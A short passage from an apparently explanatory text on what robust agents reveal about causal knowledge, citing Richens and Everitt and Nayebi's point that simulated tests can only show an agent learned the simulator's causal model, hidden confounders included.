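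Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of changes still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full graph. Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between situations that its tests never distinguish. Even a complete set of simulated tests would show only that the agent had learned the simulator's causal model. If the simulator omits a hidden common cause present in the real clinic, an agent with a perfect score will have learned a model that omits it too.
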